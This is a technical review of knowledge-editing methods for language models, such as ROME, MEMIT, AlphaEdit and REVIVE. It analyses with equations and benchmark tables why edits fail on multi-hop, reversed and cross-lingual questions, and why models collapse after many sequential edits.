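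The team's alternative, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a list outside the model. It has the model split each question into steps and check each answer against the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J's accuracy was 38.9% on questions about false facts and 85.9% on questions about real changes.

A newer model doesn't remove the problem, as LLaMA-3-8B's low reasoning scores in Pan and colleagues' tests of FiNE showed.

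### Questions that never name the subject

ROME and MEMIT store the new value under a key taken from the subject's last token. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) calls the chosen layer and this token position the "editing address". In its example, an edit makes Singapore the capital of Malaysia, and the address is the last token of "Malaysia". Liu and colleagues still take the key from this token.

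The edit changes the output for another key $k$ by $\Delta k = \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction derived for ROME.

If the edited subject's name doesn't appear in a question, the question may have no token whose key is close to $k_*$. Then $\alpha$ is near zero at every token, and the model answers as if the edit hadn't happened. For example, the edited subject for MQuAKE's question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" is the United Kingdom, but the question contains only the word "British".

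An edited model can fail even when the question names the edited subject. Suppose the question asks who is married to the prime minister of the United Kingdom, and the edit adds Rishi Sunak to the model's state at "United Kingdom". The model still has to recall who his wife is. It normally recalls such a fact at the last token of the person's name, and "Sunak" isn't in the question. Unedited models face the same difficulty, but their training text may have stated many of the combined facts directly.

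If this account is right, writing out the steps should help, because the model then names each intermediate subject itself. ROME's score on GPT-J rose from 7.4% to 19.9% with written reasoning, still well below the unedited model's 39.5%.

The RippleEdits results fit this account less well. ROME scored 37.7% on questions that describe the subject without naming it, such as those that call Prince "the founder of Paisley Park Records". That is about the same as its score on questions that name the subject, although under this account it should do badly. The model may sometimes link the description to Prince before the edited layer, and so produce a similar key. The scoring was also generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

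### Facts asked in reverse

After the Malaysia edit, a model may still give the wrong answer to "Singapore is the capital of which country?". This question's subject is Singapore, so its key differs from the one used in the edit, as Meng and colleagues noted when they described ROME's one-way edits. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduces BAKE, a benchmark for such questions, and reports serious failures for most editing methods. Putting the new fact in the prompt helped somewhat.

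Ordinary training has the same weakness, known as the reversal curse. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer with A when asked about B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce this problem and found that the model learned the reverse direction only if training also made it predict A. Even then, its internal states looked more like two separate entries than one fact usable in both directions. If that holds for language models in general, editing one entry probably wouldn't change the other.

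It may be possible to train models to store facts in a way that lets edits carry over to related facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of relational facts. Some of these models developed a bilinear representation, in which a matrix for each relation links the vectors of subject and object. Edits carried over to reversed and logically dependent facts in these models, but not in models without this structure.

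*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit fitted to one key can fail to activate from the reverse question even in diffusion models, which can read in both directions and fill in masked words anywhere in a text. As a remedy, it proposes installing keys from both sides of the statement.

### The edited sentence as a distraction

An edit can score high on locality and still cause unwanted changes. In the ROME tests, locality for GPT-2 XL fell to 14% when Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues placed the edited statement before each question about a neighbouring subject. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the larger GPT-J preferred the true answer in their tests.

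| Editor | Ordinary prompt | Edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also drops by 20 points, because the added sentence contains the wrong answer and language models tend to repeat recent words. The damage from an edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models on the same prompts. With the added sentence, this gap grows from 4 points to 30 for ROME, from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, and only from 4 to 9 for constrained fine-tuning. However, constrained fine-tuning generalizes to paraphrases much less well.

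The researchers call this the problem of "loud facts". After an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, mentioning the museum made GPT-2-medium favour "Rome" and related words such as "Vatican". CounterFact's comparative rule can't detect such changes, so the researchers also measured how much the edit shifted the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Putting the edited statement before the prompt made this shift about five times as large for ROME on GPT-J and about eleven times as large for MEMIT.

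*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports tests of ROME on GPT-J using 1,683 facts. When the edited subject appeared in the prompt, the model wrongly gave the new object in more than half of the tests. On questions about another property of the subject, the new object had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the right answer. On questions about a neighbouring subject, the figures were 24.9% and 10.5%. The paper links these errors to the model's attention, which focuses too strongly on the edited subject after the edit.

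The difference between the two kinds of question fits ROME's design. The edit can apply in full, with $\alpha$ close to 1, to a question about another property of the same subject, but it reaches a question about a neighbour only through attention.

### Why similar keys change most

Even without the edited statement in the prompt, an edit can change answers about subjects whose keys resemble the edited one. To see why, rescale every key by the covariance, writing $\tilde k = C^{-1/2}k$. The fraction then becomes

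$$\alpha = \frac{\tilde k_* \cdot \tilde k}{\|\tilde k_*\|^2} = \frac{\|\tilde k\|}{\|\tilde k_*\|}\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two rescaled keys. It is largest for long keys that point in nearly the same direction as the edited one. In ROME's two-dimensional example, the key $(1,-0.25)$ receives none of the change, even though its first entry is the same as that of the edited key $(1,1)$.

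Facts that people would consider unrelated can have overlapping keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted side effects come mainly from correlations between the model's internal representations, which can differ from human ideas of what belongs together. A benchmark built from a database of facts can miss side effects on these seemingly unrelated facts.

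Locality tests can also fail simply because the dataset's answer isn't the one the model gave before the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) compared the dataset's answers to 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions with those of the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They agreed on only about 33%. On the rest, scoring an edited model against the dataset's answer doesn't show whether the edit changed the model's answer.

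### How an edit distorts a ring of entities

In a real model, it is hard to list everything that one edit should and shouldn't affect. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided this problem by inventing a small world with known rules. It has 2,048 entities, which they arranged in a circle in three random orders. Each order has eight relations, which link an entity to those one to four places away in either direction. One fact might be that entity 5 is two places clockwise from entity 9 in the first order.

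They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on random walks through these relations. It recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts, depending on the order, and could also infer relations that its training data never stated directly. When they plotted the model's internal states in two dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

They then used ROME to change one fact and compared the distances between entities before and after. If $D_\varnothing$ holds all pairwise distances in the unedited model and $D_*$ those in the edited one, the distortion is

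$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. $R$ is zero if every distance stays the same. The next table shows the average results for false facts, by how many places the new answer was from the old one. Both rows concern relations that ROME was supposed to preserve.

| | 1 place | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
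|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion $R$ | 1.80 | 20.84 | 25.32 | 27.28 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.9 | −66.7 | −75.5 | −75.4 |

A single edit could wipe out most of what the model knew. The damage grows with distance, but mostly between one place and two, and accuracy hardly falls after that. One possible reason follows from the formula for $\Delta k$. If a more distant answer needs a longer residual $r$, the edit also pushes every key that overlaps with the edited one farther.

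Correcting facts that the model had learned wrongly also lowered its accuracy, by about 22 points on average, although the edits made the facts more consistent with one another. Across these edits, distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

A two-layer model is much easier to break than a large one, where a single ROME edit usually lowers locality by a few points. The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose internal states arrange the months in a ring. They edited facts such as which month comes eight months after January. As the false answers moved from one to three months away from the true ones, the ring became more distorted and scores on a general reasoning test fell gradually. But each of these models had received 36 MEMIT edits, so the result is little evidence of what one edit does. Each month was also the subject of three edits, and MEMIT edits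 to the same subject can conflict.

### From English to other languages

A corrected fact should hold in every language the model uses. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English and tested them in four other languages. The table gives results for Llama on a multilingual version of CounterFact. Success is the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one. AlphaEdit, a later method related to MEMIT, restricts the update to protect existing knowledge. The last two columns describe ROME's edit at layer 20.

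| Language of the question | AlphaEdit success | ROME success | Fraction $\alpha$ | Orthogonal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | 50.8 | 1 | 0 |
| German | 89.6 | 72.6 | 0.212 | 0.913 |
| Hindi | 58.7 | 49.6 | 0.025 | 0.901 |
| Urdu | 54.1 | 46.7 | 0.015 | 0.882 |
| Chinese | 57.9 | 33.6 | 0.086 | 0.966 |

AlphaEdit's results show transfer between languages more clearly than ROME's or MEMIT's. Its edits carried over well to German but much less to the other three languages. The other two methods' results are hard to interpret because they often failed even in English, where ROME succeeded in only half of the cases, far below its usual score, and MEMIT in only 5.2%.

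Verma and colleagues explain the losses by comparing the English edit with the one that the other language would need. Let $r_1$ be the English residual, and let $r_2$ be the residual of an edit made directly in German. At the German key, the English edit delivers $\alpha r_1$, which leaves a gap of $r_2 - \alpha r_1$. They split $r_2$ into a part along the English residual and a part at right angles to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp$. By Pythagoras,

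$$\frac{\|r_2-\alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

If more of the edit reaches the German key, the first term can shrink but the second can't, because ROME moves outputs only along $r_1$ and the second term measures the part orthogonal to it. The table's last column gives the length of this orthogonal part relative to $r_1$.

For German, $\gamma$ averages 0.470, so the needed change is about 1.03 times as long as the English residual. After the English edit, a gap of about 0.95 times the residual's length remains. The edit therefore closes only about 8% of the gap in German and less than 1% in Hindi.

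For 82 facts, the team picked whichever of seven layers made the orthogonal part smallest. That part still averaged 0.77 to 0.80, so a poor choice of layer isn't the main cause.

Before editing, they also trained layers 16 to 25 to represent the same subject similarly in each language. The fraction $\alpha$ rose sharply, to 0.858 for German and 0.618 for Hindi, while the orthogonal part stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. ROME's success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.2% in Urdu and from 33.6% to 39.5% in Chinese, but it barely changed in Hindi and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German. The training also lowered accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points.

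The geometry explains only part of the behaviour. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with the loss in edit success, at 0.11 to 0.22 depending on the language. ROME also did better in Hindi than in Chinese, although less of the edit reached the Hindi keys. In some of its Hindi successes, the unedited model may already have preferred the new answer.

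## Why models fail after many edits in a row

One edit can change answers it shouldn't, but the model normally still works. After hundreds or thousands of edits in a row, a model often can't recall earlier edits, accept new ones or write a coherent sentence. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one joint update and left it usable, so the number of facts alone doesn't explain these failures.

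### Slow forgetting, then sudden loss

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tracked this decline in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact records, in which no subject appeared twice, and edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time without restoring the weights between edits. As they edited, they checked whether each new edit worked, how many earlier edits still held, and how well the model did on four language tasks, including judging sentiment and spotting paraphrases.

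With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but locality fell steadily, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, and its scores on the language tasks declined. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, it lost nearly everything at once. Gupta and colleagues call these two phases gradual and catastrophic forgetting.

MEMIT, also applied to one fact at a time, went through the same phases more slowly. GPT-J kept its scores on the language tasks for most of the run, while GPT-2 XL lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before the sudden loss.

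| | Constrained fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New edits succeed | Throughout | Almost always, until the sudden loss | Somewhat less often than with ROME |
| Earlier edits forgotten | Nearly all, quickly | Few at first | About a third as many as with ROME |
| Sudden loss | Not observed | After 100 to 1,000 edits | After about 1,400 edits |
| One edit can break an intact model | No | Yes | No |

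Since no two edits shared a subject, forgetting an earlier edit means that later edits changed the output for a different subject's key. The fraction $\alpha$ from ROME's update shows how these changes can add up, so that a model can forget a fact even if no single edit noticeably harms it. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,000 later edits shifts the output for an earlier fact's key by 0.02 of that edit's residual, and all the residuals have the same length. If the residuals point in unrelated directions, the shifts partly cancel, and the output moves by about $0.02\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.6$ residual lengths. If they all point the same way, it moves by 20 residual lengths.

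Plain ROME and MEMIT have no mechanism to stop this drift. Each update limits how far the layer's outputs move from their values after the previous edit, not from their values in the original model.

### Single edits that break a model

Gupta and colleagues also took the edits that set off ROME's sudden losses and made them first, on an unedited model. The model still broke. On average, these "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, yet they still succeeded in inserting the new facts. By contrast, the fact that finally broke the MEMIT model did not break an unedited model when it was inserted first.

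The team took this for a fundamental limitation of ROME, but most of the problem was a fault in the code. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) blames the original implementation, and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) identifies a mismatch between two versions of the key. One is the average $\bar k$ over texts with random prefixes, which ROME's description calls for. The other is the key $k^u$ of the bare prompt, without a prefix. If an implementation uses both in one update, the formula becomes

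$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^T}{\bar k^T C^{-1} k^u}$$

The denominator is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the update very large.

In ROME's two-dimensional example, $C=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\bar k=(1,1)$, so the normal denominator is 1.25. If the bare prompt's key is $k^u=(1,-0.2)$, the denominator is $0.25-0.2=0.05$, and the same residual $r$ produces an update 25 times as large. The output for the common key $(1,0)$ then moves by five times the residual instead of a fifth of it. Multiplying the update by $k^u$ still gives exactly $r$, so the edited prompt gets its new answer even though the update badly disrupts the layer's outputs for other keys. This would explain why the disabling edits counted as successes.

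The two keys probably differ most when the prompt starts with a one-word subject, because the subject's bare key is then computed without any earlier text.

### How far the correction helps

With the corrected method, r-ROME, updates to GPT-J were orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly in size. *Rebuilding ROME* reports that the model went through 5,000 edits in a row without collapsing. The same fault may therefore partly explain ROME's poor results in the 2022 comparison with MEMIT, where its performance was already declining by 32 edits.

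*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* tested this correction in C-ROME, which uses the prefixed key throughout the update. The models stayed stable, but edits to the facts that had caused collapse mostly failed, because the key of the bare prompt is too far from the average key to receive the new value.

The proposed remedy is to put one of the random prefixes in front of the prompt at test time. Edit success on these facts then reached 100%, although generalization was only 16.9% in GPT-2 XL and 32.9% in GPT-J. The remedy changes only the test prompt, so someone who types the prompt without a prefix still won't get the new answer.

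The key mismatch also can't explain everything Gupta and colleagues saw. ROME's locality declined well before any disabling edit, and MEMIT broke down without one. The same happens in newer models. When Ren and colleagues applied MEMIT to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, edit success was still 71% after 500 edits but zero after 1,000. Damage must build up over the sequence, and two papers from 2026 propose different locations for it.

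### Damage to the strong directions of the weights

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, look at the weight matrices themselves. Their tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. The parts with the largest singular values are the dominant directions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's general abilities depend mostly on these directions, and that repeated edits destroy them.

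They tested this on the feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-3-8B. When they rebuilt the matrices using only the directions with the largest singular values, enough to make up 5% of the total, the model kept about 63% of its performance on four language tasks. They then ranked the directions by singular value, divided them into ten groups that each held a tenth of the total, and added random noise of equal total size to one group at a time. Noise did severe damage in the two groups with the largest singular values and little in the three with the smallest.

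The result of the noise test may reflect the directions along which inputs are typically largest, rather than anything special about the dominant parts of the matrix. The top groups contain fewer directions, so each of those directions receives more noise. When the total noise is fixed, the disturbance to the output depends on how large the inputs typically are along each direction in the group.

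The team also made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and general ability held up for about ten rounds, then deteriorated, and were almost gone by round 20. To follow the weights, they compared the dominant part of the edited matrix, $\hat W_t$, with that of the original, $\hat W_0$:

$$LS_t = \frac{\langle \hat W_t, \hat W_0\rangle_F}{\|\hat W_t\|_F\,\|\hat W_0\|_F}$$

The cosine similarity of the two matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers, dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. Individual dominant directions rotated more gradually and were nearly at right angles to the originals by round 20. This timing is consistent with a link between the rotation and the drop in performance, but it doesn't establish that the rotation came first.

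### REVIVE

A better test is to protect the dominant directions and see whether the model survives. REVIVE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, does this by filtering the updates of an existing editor. It finds the smallest number $m$ of dominant parts whose singular values reach a chosen share of the total. It then removes everything in the update that reads from or writes to those directions. With the first $m$ vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ as the columns of $U_m$ and $V_m$, the filtered update is

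$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_mU_m^T)\,\Delta W\,(I - V_mV_m^T)$$

For example, let $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and set the threshold at 70%. The first direction alone has 75% of the total, so REVIVE protects it:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\0.1&0.5\end{pmatrix} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta W_{\text{safe}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

For the key $(1,1)$, the unfiltered update shifts the output by $(0.6,0.6)$ and the filtered one by $(0,0.5)$. REVIVE removes part of each edit to protect the layer.

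Over a long sequence of edits, the gains from that tradeoff outweigh the losses. The table shows scores in percent after 10,000 edits in 100 rounds, without and with REVIVE. AlphaEdit and NSE are editors built for long sequences.

| Model and editor | Generalization, CounterFact | Locality, CounterFact | Edit success, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-3-8B**, unedited | 9.4 | 89.7 | 35.7 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 → 84.6 | 48.1 → 62.2 | 0.1 → 83.5 |
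| AlphaEdit | 56.9 → 90.1 | 52.3 → 60.2 | 90.6 → 93.4 |
| NSE | 44.4 → 92.3 | 86.1 → 65.7 | 45.6 → 94.4 |
| **GPT-J**, unedited | 17.7 | 83.5 | 26.5 |
| MEMIT | 52.7 → 87.8 | 53.6 → 66.5 | 0.1 → 88.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8 → 93.9 | 60.8 → 67.4 | 87.8 → 97.5 |

The CounterFact scores appear to follow the comparative rule, under which random guessing scores about 50%, so MEMIT alone had effectively destroyed both models. LLaMA-3's scores on the language tasks fell to almost zero within 3,000 edits with MEMIT and 8,000 with AlphaEdit. With REVIVE, the edited models kept an average of 86% of their original performance after all 10,000 edits.

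REVIVE protected facts about neighbouring subjects much less well. Locality in LLaMA-3 was still 24 to 30 points below the unedited model with every editor in the table. NSE's locality fell when the team added REVIVE. They attribute the drop to NSE's edits having failed without REVIVE, which left neighbouring facts unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues then doubled the sequence to 20,000 CounterFact edits on LLaMA-3. REVIVE improved edit success by an average of 75% over the same editors without it. It also worked across a wide range of thresholds, so the exact boundary of the protected region seems to matter little.

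These results show that the filter works, but not necessarily for the reason given. Filtering also makes each update smaller, which may account for most of the benefit. Over 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the norm of the layer 3 weight matrix grew from 106 to 20,947 with MEMIT alone, but only to 163 with REVIVE added.

Growth on that scale could also cause the rotation by itself. Once the accumulated edits are many times larger than the original matrix, the largest parts of the edited matrix come from the edits, regardless of how they affected the old directions. Removing equally large pieces of each update along random directions would help separate the two explanations.

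### Distortion of the weak directions in the hidden states

Ren and colleagues study a layer's outputs rather than its weights. In their account, the outputs of a feed-forward layer vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Even a small edit can therefore shift the outputs along one of these low-variation directions by far more than they normally vary.

To measure this, take a layer's outputs $h$ for $n$ ordinary inputs, subtract their mean, and put them into the columns of a matrix $H$. The singular value decomposition of $H$ gives directions $u_k$ with singular values $\sigma_k$, where $k$ numbers the directions and is not a key. Since the squared components of all the outputs along $u_k$ add up to $\sigma_k^2$, their typical size is

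$$\mathrm{RMS}_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(u_k^T h_j)^2} = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt n}$$

An edit changes the output by $\Delta h$. The derivation in the paper allows for a nonlinearity $\phi$ after the matrix and uses a first-order approximation, $\Delta h\approx J_\phi\,\Delta W x$, where $J_\phi$ holds the slopes of $\phi$. ROME and MEMIT edit the second feed-forward matrix, which has no nonlinearity after it, so $\Delta h=\Delta W x$ holds exactly in the first layer they change. The part of the change along $u_k$ is $c_k=u_k^T\Delta h$, and the relative change is

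$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\mathrm{RMS}_k} = \frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the outputs typically measure 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and an edit shifts both by 0.1. Then $R_k$ is 0.01 for the strong direction and 10 for the weak one.

Over $T$ edits the shifts add up. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits, $R_k^{(T)}\approx T\,R_k^{(1)}$. With random signs it would grow only in proportion to $\sqrt T$. Ren and colleagues argue that these distortions disturb the geometry that later layers rely on, and that the directions also shift as edits accumulate, which makes the problem worse.

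So far this is mostly a definition. Dividing by a small number gives a large one, but only experiments can show whether that harms the model. The paper acknowledges this and presents the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis that doesn't assume weak directions carry any meaning.

### Does $R_k$ track the collapse?

The main evidence is a set of rank correlations between $R_k$ and editing performance at different points in the sequence of edits. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance always fell when $R_k$ rose. Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level. WISE stores edits in added parameters.

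| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86* | −0.86* | −0.91* | −0.86* |
| MEMIT | −0.96* | −0.42 | −0.73* | −0.81* |
| WISE | −0.77* | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The strong correlations for ROME and MEMIT are weak evidence for the theory. The significance levels imply only nine data points per editor. $R_k$ rises and performance falls as edits accumulate, so anything else that grows steadily over the sequence, including the size of the weights, would also correlate with failure. The correlations also use the median of $R_k$ over all directions, not its value in the weak directions that the theory concerns. AlphaEdit, which held up best, showed no significant correlation.

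The account based on weak directions also fits poorly with which layers are edited. Effective rank estimates how many directions a layer's outputs use. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 79% of the full dimension at layer 5 and 25% at layer 31, the last layer. The weak directions are therefore most pronounced at the end of the model, while ROME and MEMIT mostly edit early layers. This doesn't refute the account, because early edits also affect later layers, but the edited layers themselves show little of the collapse in dimension that the account assumes.

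Some of the largest values of $R_k$ may be numerical artefacts. After one ROME edit, $R_k$ at layer 5 averaged 339 over 4,096 directions, and a single value of about 1.4 million accounts for nearly all of that average. The singular value for that direction was some 57 million times smaller than the largest one, a ratio beyond what ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can resolve. Unless the calculation used higher precision, that small singular value could be rounding error.

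After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ exceeded 1 in more than 99.9% of directions at layers 5 to 30, including the strong ones. The change in layer 30's output had the same average length, 9.00, for all three editors, but the change in layer 31's output averaged only 0.03 to 0.53. An edit is very unlikely to have caused this pattern, because layer 31 receives what layer 30 adds to the state.

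At some layers, the outputs before and after the edit may have come from different texts. Two unrelated outputs typically differ by 1.1 to 1.4 times the normal size in every direction. The average $R_k$ at layer 15 after an AlphaEdit edit is about 1.1 when the one extreme direction is excluded. The published numbers aren't enough to confirm or rule this out, but they are poor evidence that a single edit overwhelms the weak directions.

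Other measurements in the same paper point toward the strong directions. Ren and colleagues compared the leading directions of layer 30's outputs before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means the directions still match.

| Editor and number of edits | Top 10 directions | Top 200 directions | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 10 | 0.971 | 0.412 | 73% |
| ROME, 20 | 0.274 | 0.003 | 43% |
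| ROME, 50 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 2% |
| AlphaEdit, full dataset | 0.962 | 0.067 | 69% |

With AlphaEdit, the match over 200 directions was almost gone, but the ten strongest directions still matched and most edits still worked. With ROME, the model failed at about the point where the ten strongest also changed. The ROME code came from a shared library, and the paper doesn't state whether it included the key correction, so the old fault may have made the model fail sooner.

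### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts use the words "strong" and "weak" for different things. Zhang and colleagues rank directions by how much the weights amplify them, and Ren and colleagues by how much the outputs vary along them. If the columns of $K$ are the keys of ordinary text, then $H=WK$ apart from the subtraction of the mean, and

$$HH^T = W\,(KK^T)\,W^T$$

The variation in the outputs thus depends on the inputs as well as the weights. Suppose a matrix amplifies one direction by 10 and another by 1, while the inputs typically measure 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second. The outputs then measure 1 and 10, so the direction the matrix amplifies most is the weaker one in the outputs. The weights and the outputs would have the same dominant direction if the inputs were about equally large in every direction.

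Both accounts can therefore be true. An edit's largest relative change may be in a weak direction, where it has little effect on the model, while a smaller relative change in a strong direction causes most of the harm.

They do differ in practice on where an edit is safe. REVIVE confines updates to the weaker directions of the weights. If the rankings overlap substantially, Ren and colleagues would expect the greatest distortion in those directions, yet models edited with REVIVE kept most of their abilities. Distortion of weak directions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of collapse, although measuring $R_k$ in a model edited with REVIVE would test this more directly. The evidence for damage to strong directions is better because it includes an intervention, but the effect of that damage still has to be separated from the effect of weight growth.

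## AlphaEdit and later methods for keeping a model intact

MEMIT has to balance adding new facts against changing the outputs for keys that ordinary text produces. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this trade-off with *AlphaEdit*, which filters each update to allow only changes that leave those outputs as they were. REVIVE, a later method, filters each update by the strong directions of the weight matrix instead.

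### Projecting an update onto unused directions

The method starts from $C = K_0K_0^T$, where the columns of $K_0$ are keys collected from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Each eigenvector $u$ of $C$ is a direction in key space, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of all those keys along $u$. If the eigenvalue is zero, no sampled key has any component in that direction. AlphaEdit puts the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero into the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projector

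$$P = \hat U\hat U^T$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps only the part that lies along unused directions, which together make up the null space.

The proof of protection is short. For an unused direction, $\|K_0^Tu\|^2 = u^TCu = 0$, so $K_0^Tu = 0$ and therefore $PK_0 = 0$. An update of the form $\Delta P$ then gives

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0$$

With ordinary keys safe, the objective no longer needs MEMIT's preservation term. AlphaEdit adds a penalty on the size of the update and another on changes to the outputs for $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits:

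$$\min_\Delta\ \|(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\|^2+\|\Delta P\|^2+\|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

Here $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts. With the residuals $R=V_1-WK_1$, the solution is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP+K_1K_1^TP+I)^{-1}$$

Ordinary keys get a guarantee, while earlier edits get only a penalty, so a later edit can still weaken them.

The guarantee also fails if anything multiplies the update on the right after $P$. Sugawara and Okada (2026) showed this in *FedAlphaEdit* by merging AlphaEdit updates from several simulated institutions, weighting each update with a matrix. About 14% of the merged update, measured by its norm, lay outside the null space. On GPT-2 XL, edit success was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one editor made the same 5,000 edits. Their merging rule, which accounts for the projection, recovered most of the loss.

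### Why a thresholded null space leaks

In ROME's two-dimensional example, ordinary text contains the key $(1,0)$ four times and $(0,1)$ once, and the edit should shift the output for $k_*=(1,1)$ by $r=(-1,1)$. Suppose AlphaEdit protects the direction $(1,0)$. Then $P=\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ and $Pk_*=(0,1)$. Without the penalty on size, the update is

$$\frac{r\,(Pk_*)^T}{k_*^TPk_*} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

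The output for $(1,0)$ doesn't change, and the whole change falls on $(0,1)$. The size penalty adds 1 to the denominator, which halves the update, so the edited key gets only half the change it needs.

But ordinary text contains $(0,1)$ once, so it isn't unused. The eigenvalues of $C$ are 4 and 1, so its null space contains only the zero vector. To protect only $(1,0)$, an editor has to treat every eigenvalue below some threshold as zero. Fang and colleagues do the same in real models, with a threshold of 0.01. The table compares the toy update, without the size penalty, with the two earlier updates.

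| Update | Change for (1,0) | Change for (0,1) | Squared changes over the five ordinary keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without $C$ | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| ROME | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Projected | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | 2.0 |

The projected update disturbs ordinary text more in total than ROME does, because ROME's formula minimises that total. Projection protects common keys completely but leaves rare ones more exposed.

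How much can leak depends on how far the weights have moved. If the threshold is $\varepsilon$, every direction open to editing has an eigenvalue below $\varepsilon$, and so

$$\|\Delta K_0\|_F \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|\Delta\|_F$$

With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the disturbance can reach 14% of the size of the total weight change. That is harmless after one edit, but not if the weights keep growing.

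*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leak in LLaMA-3-8B over 2,000 consecutive edits. The leak grew throughout and was often larger than the disturbance from MEMIT, which has no projection.

### AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 batches of 100. Two of the methods they compared, RECT and PRUNE, constrain an update after another editor has computed it. RECT keeps only the largest entries of the update, and PRUNE limits the condition number of the edited matrix (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value). Each cell gives edit success, generalization and locality in percent, under the comparative rule.

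| Editor | LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 / 64.8 / 49.8 | 86.2 / 86.9 / 53.9 | 82.1 / 78.6 / 53.0 |
| RECT | 66.1 / 63.6 / 61.4 | 98.8 / 86.6 / 72.2 | 92.2 / 81.2 / 65.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 |

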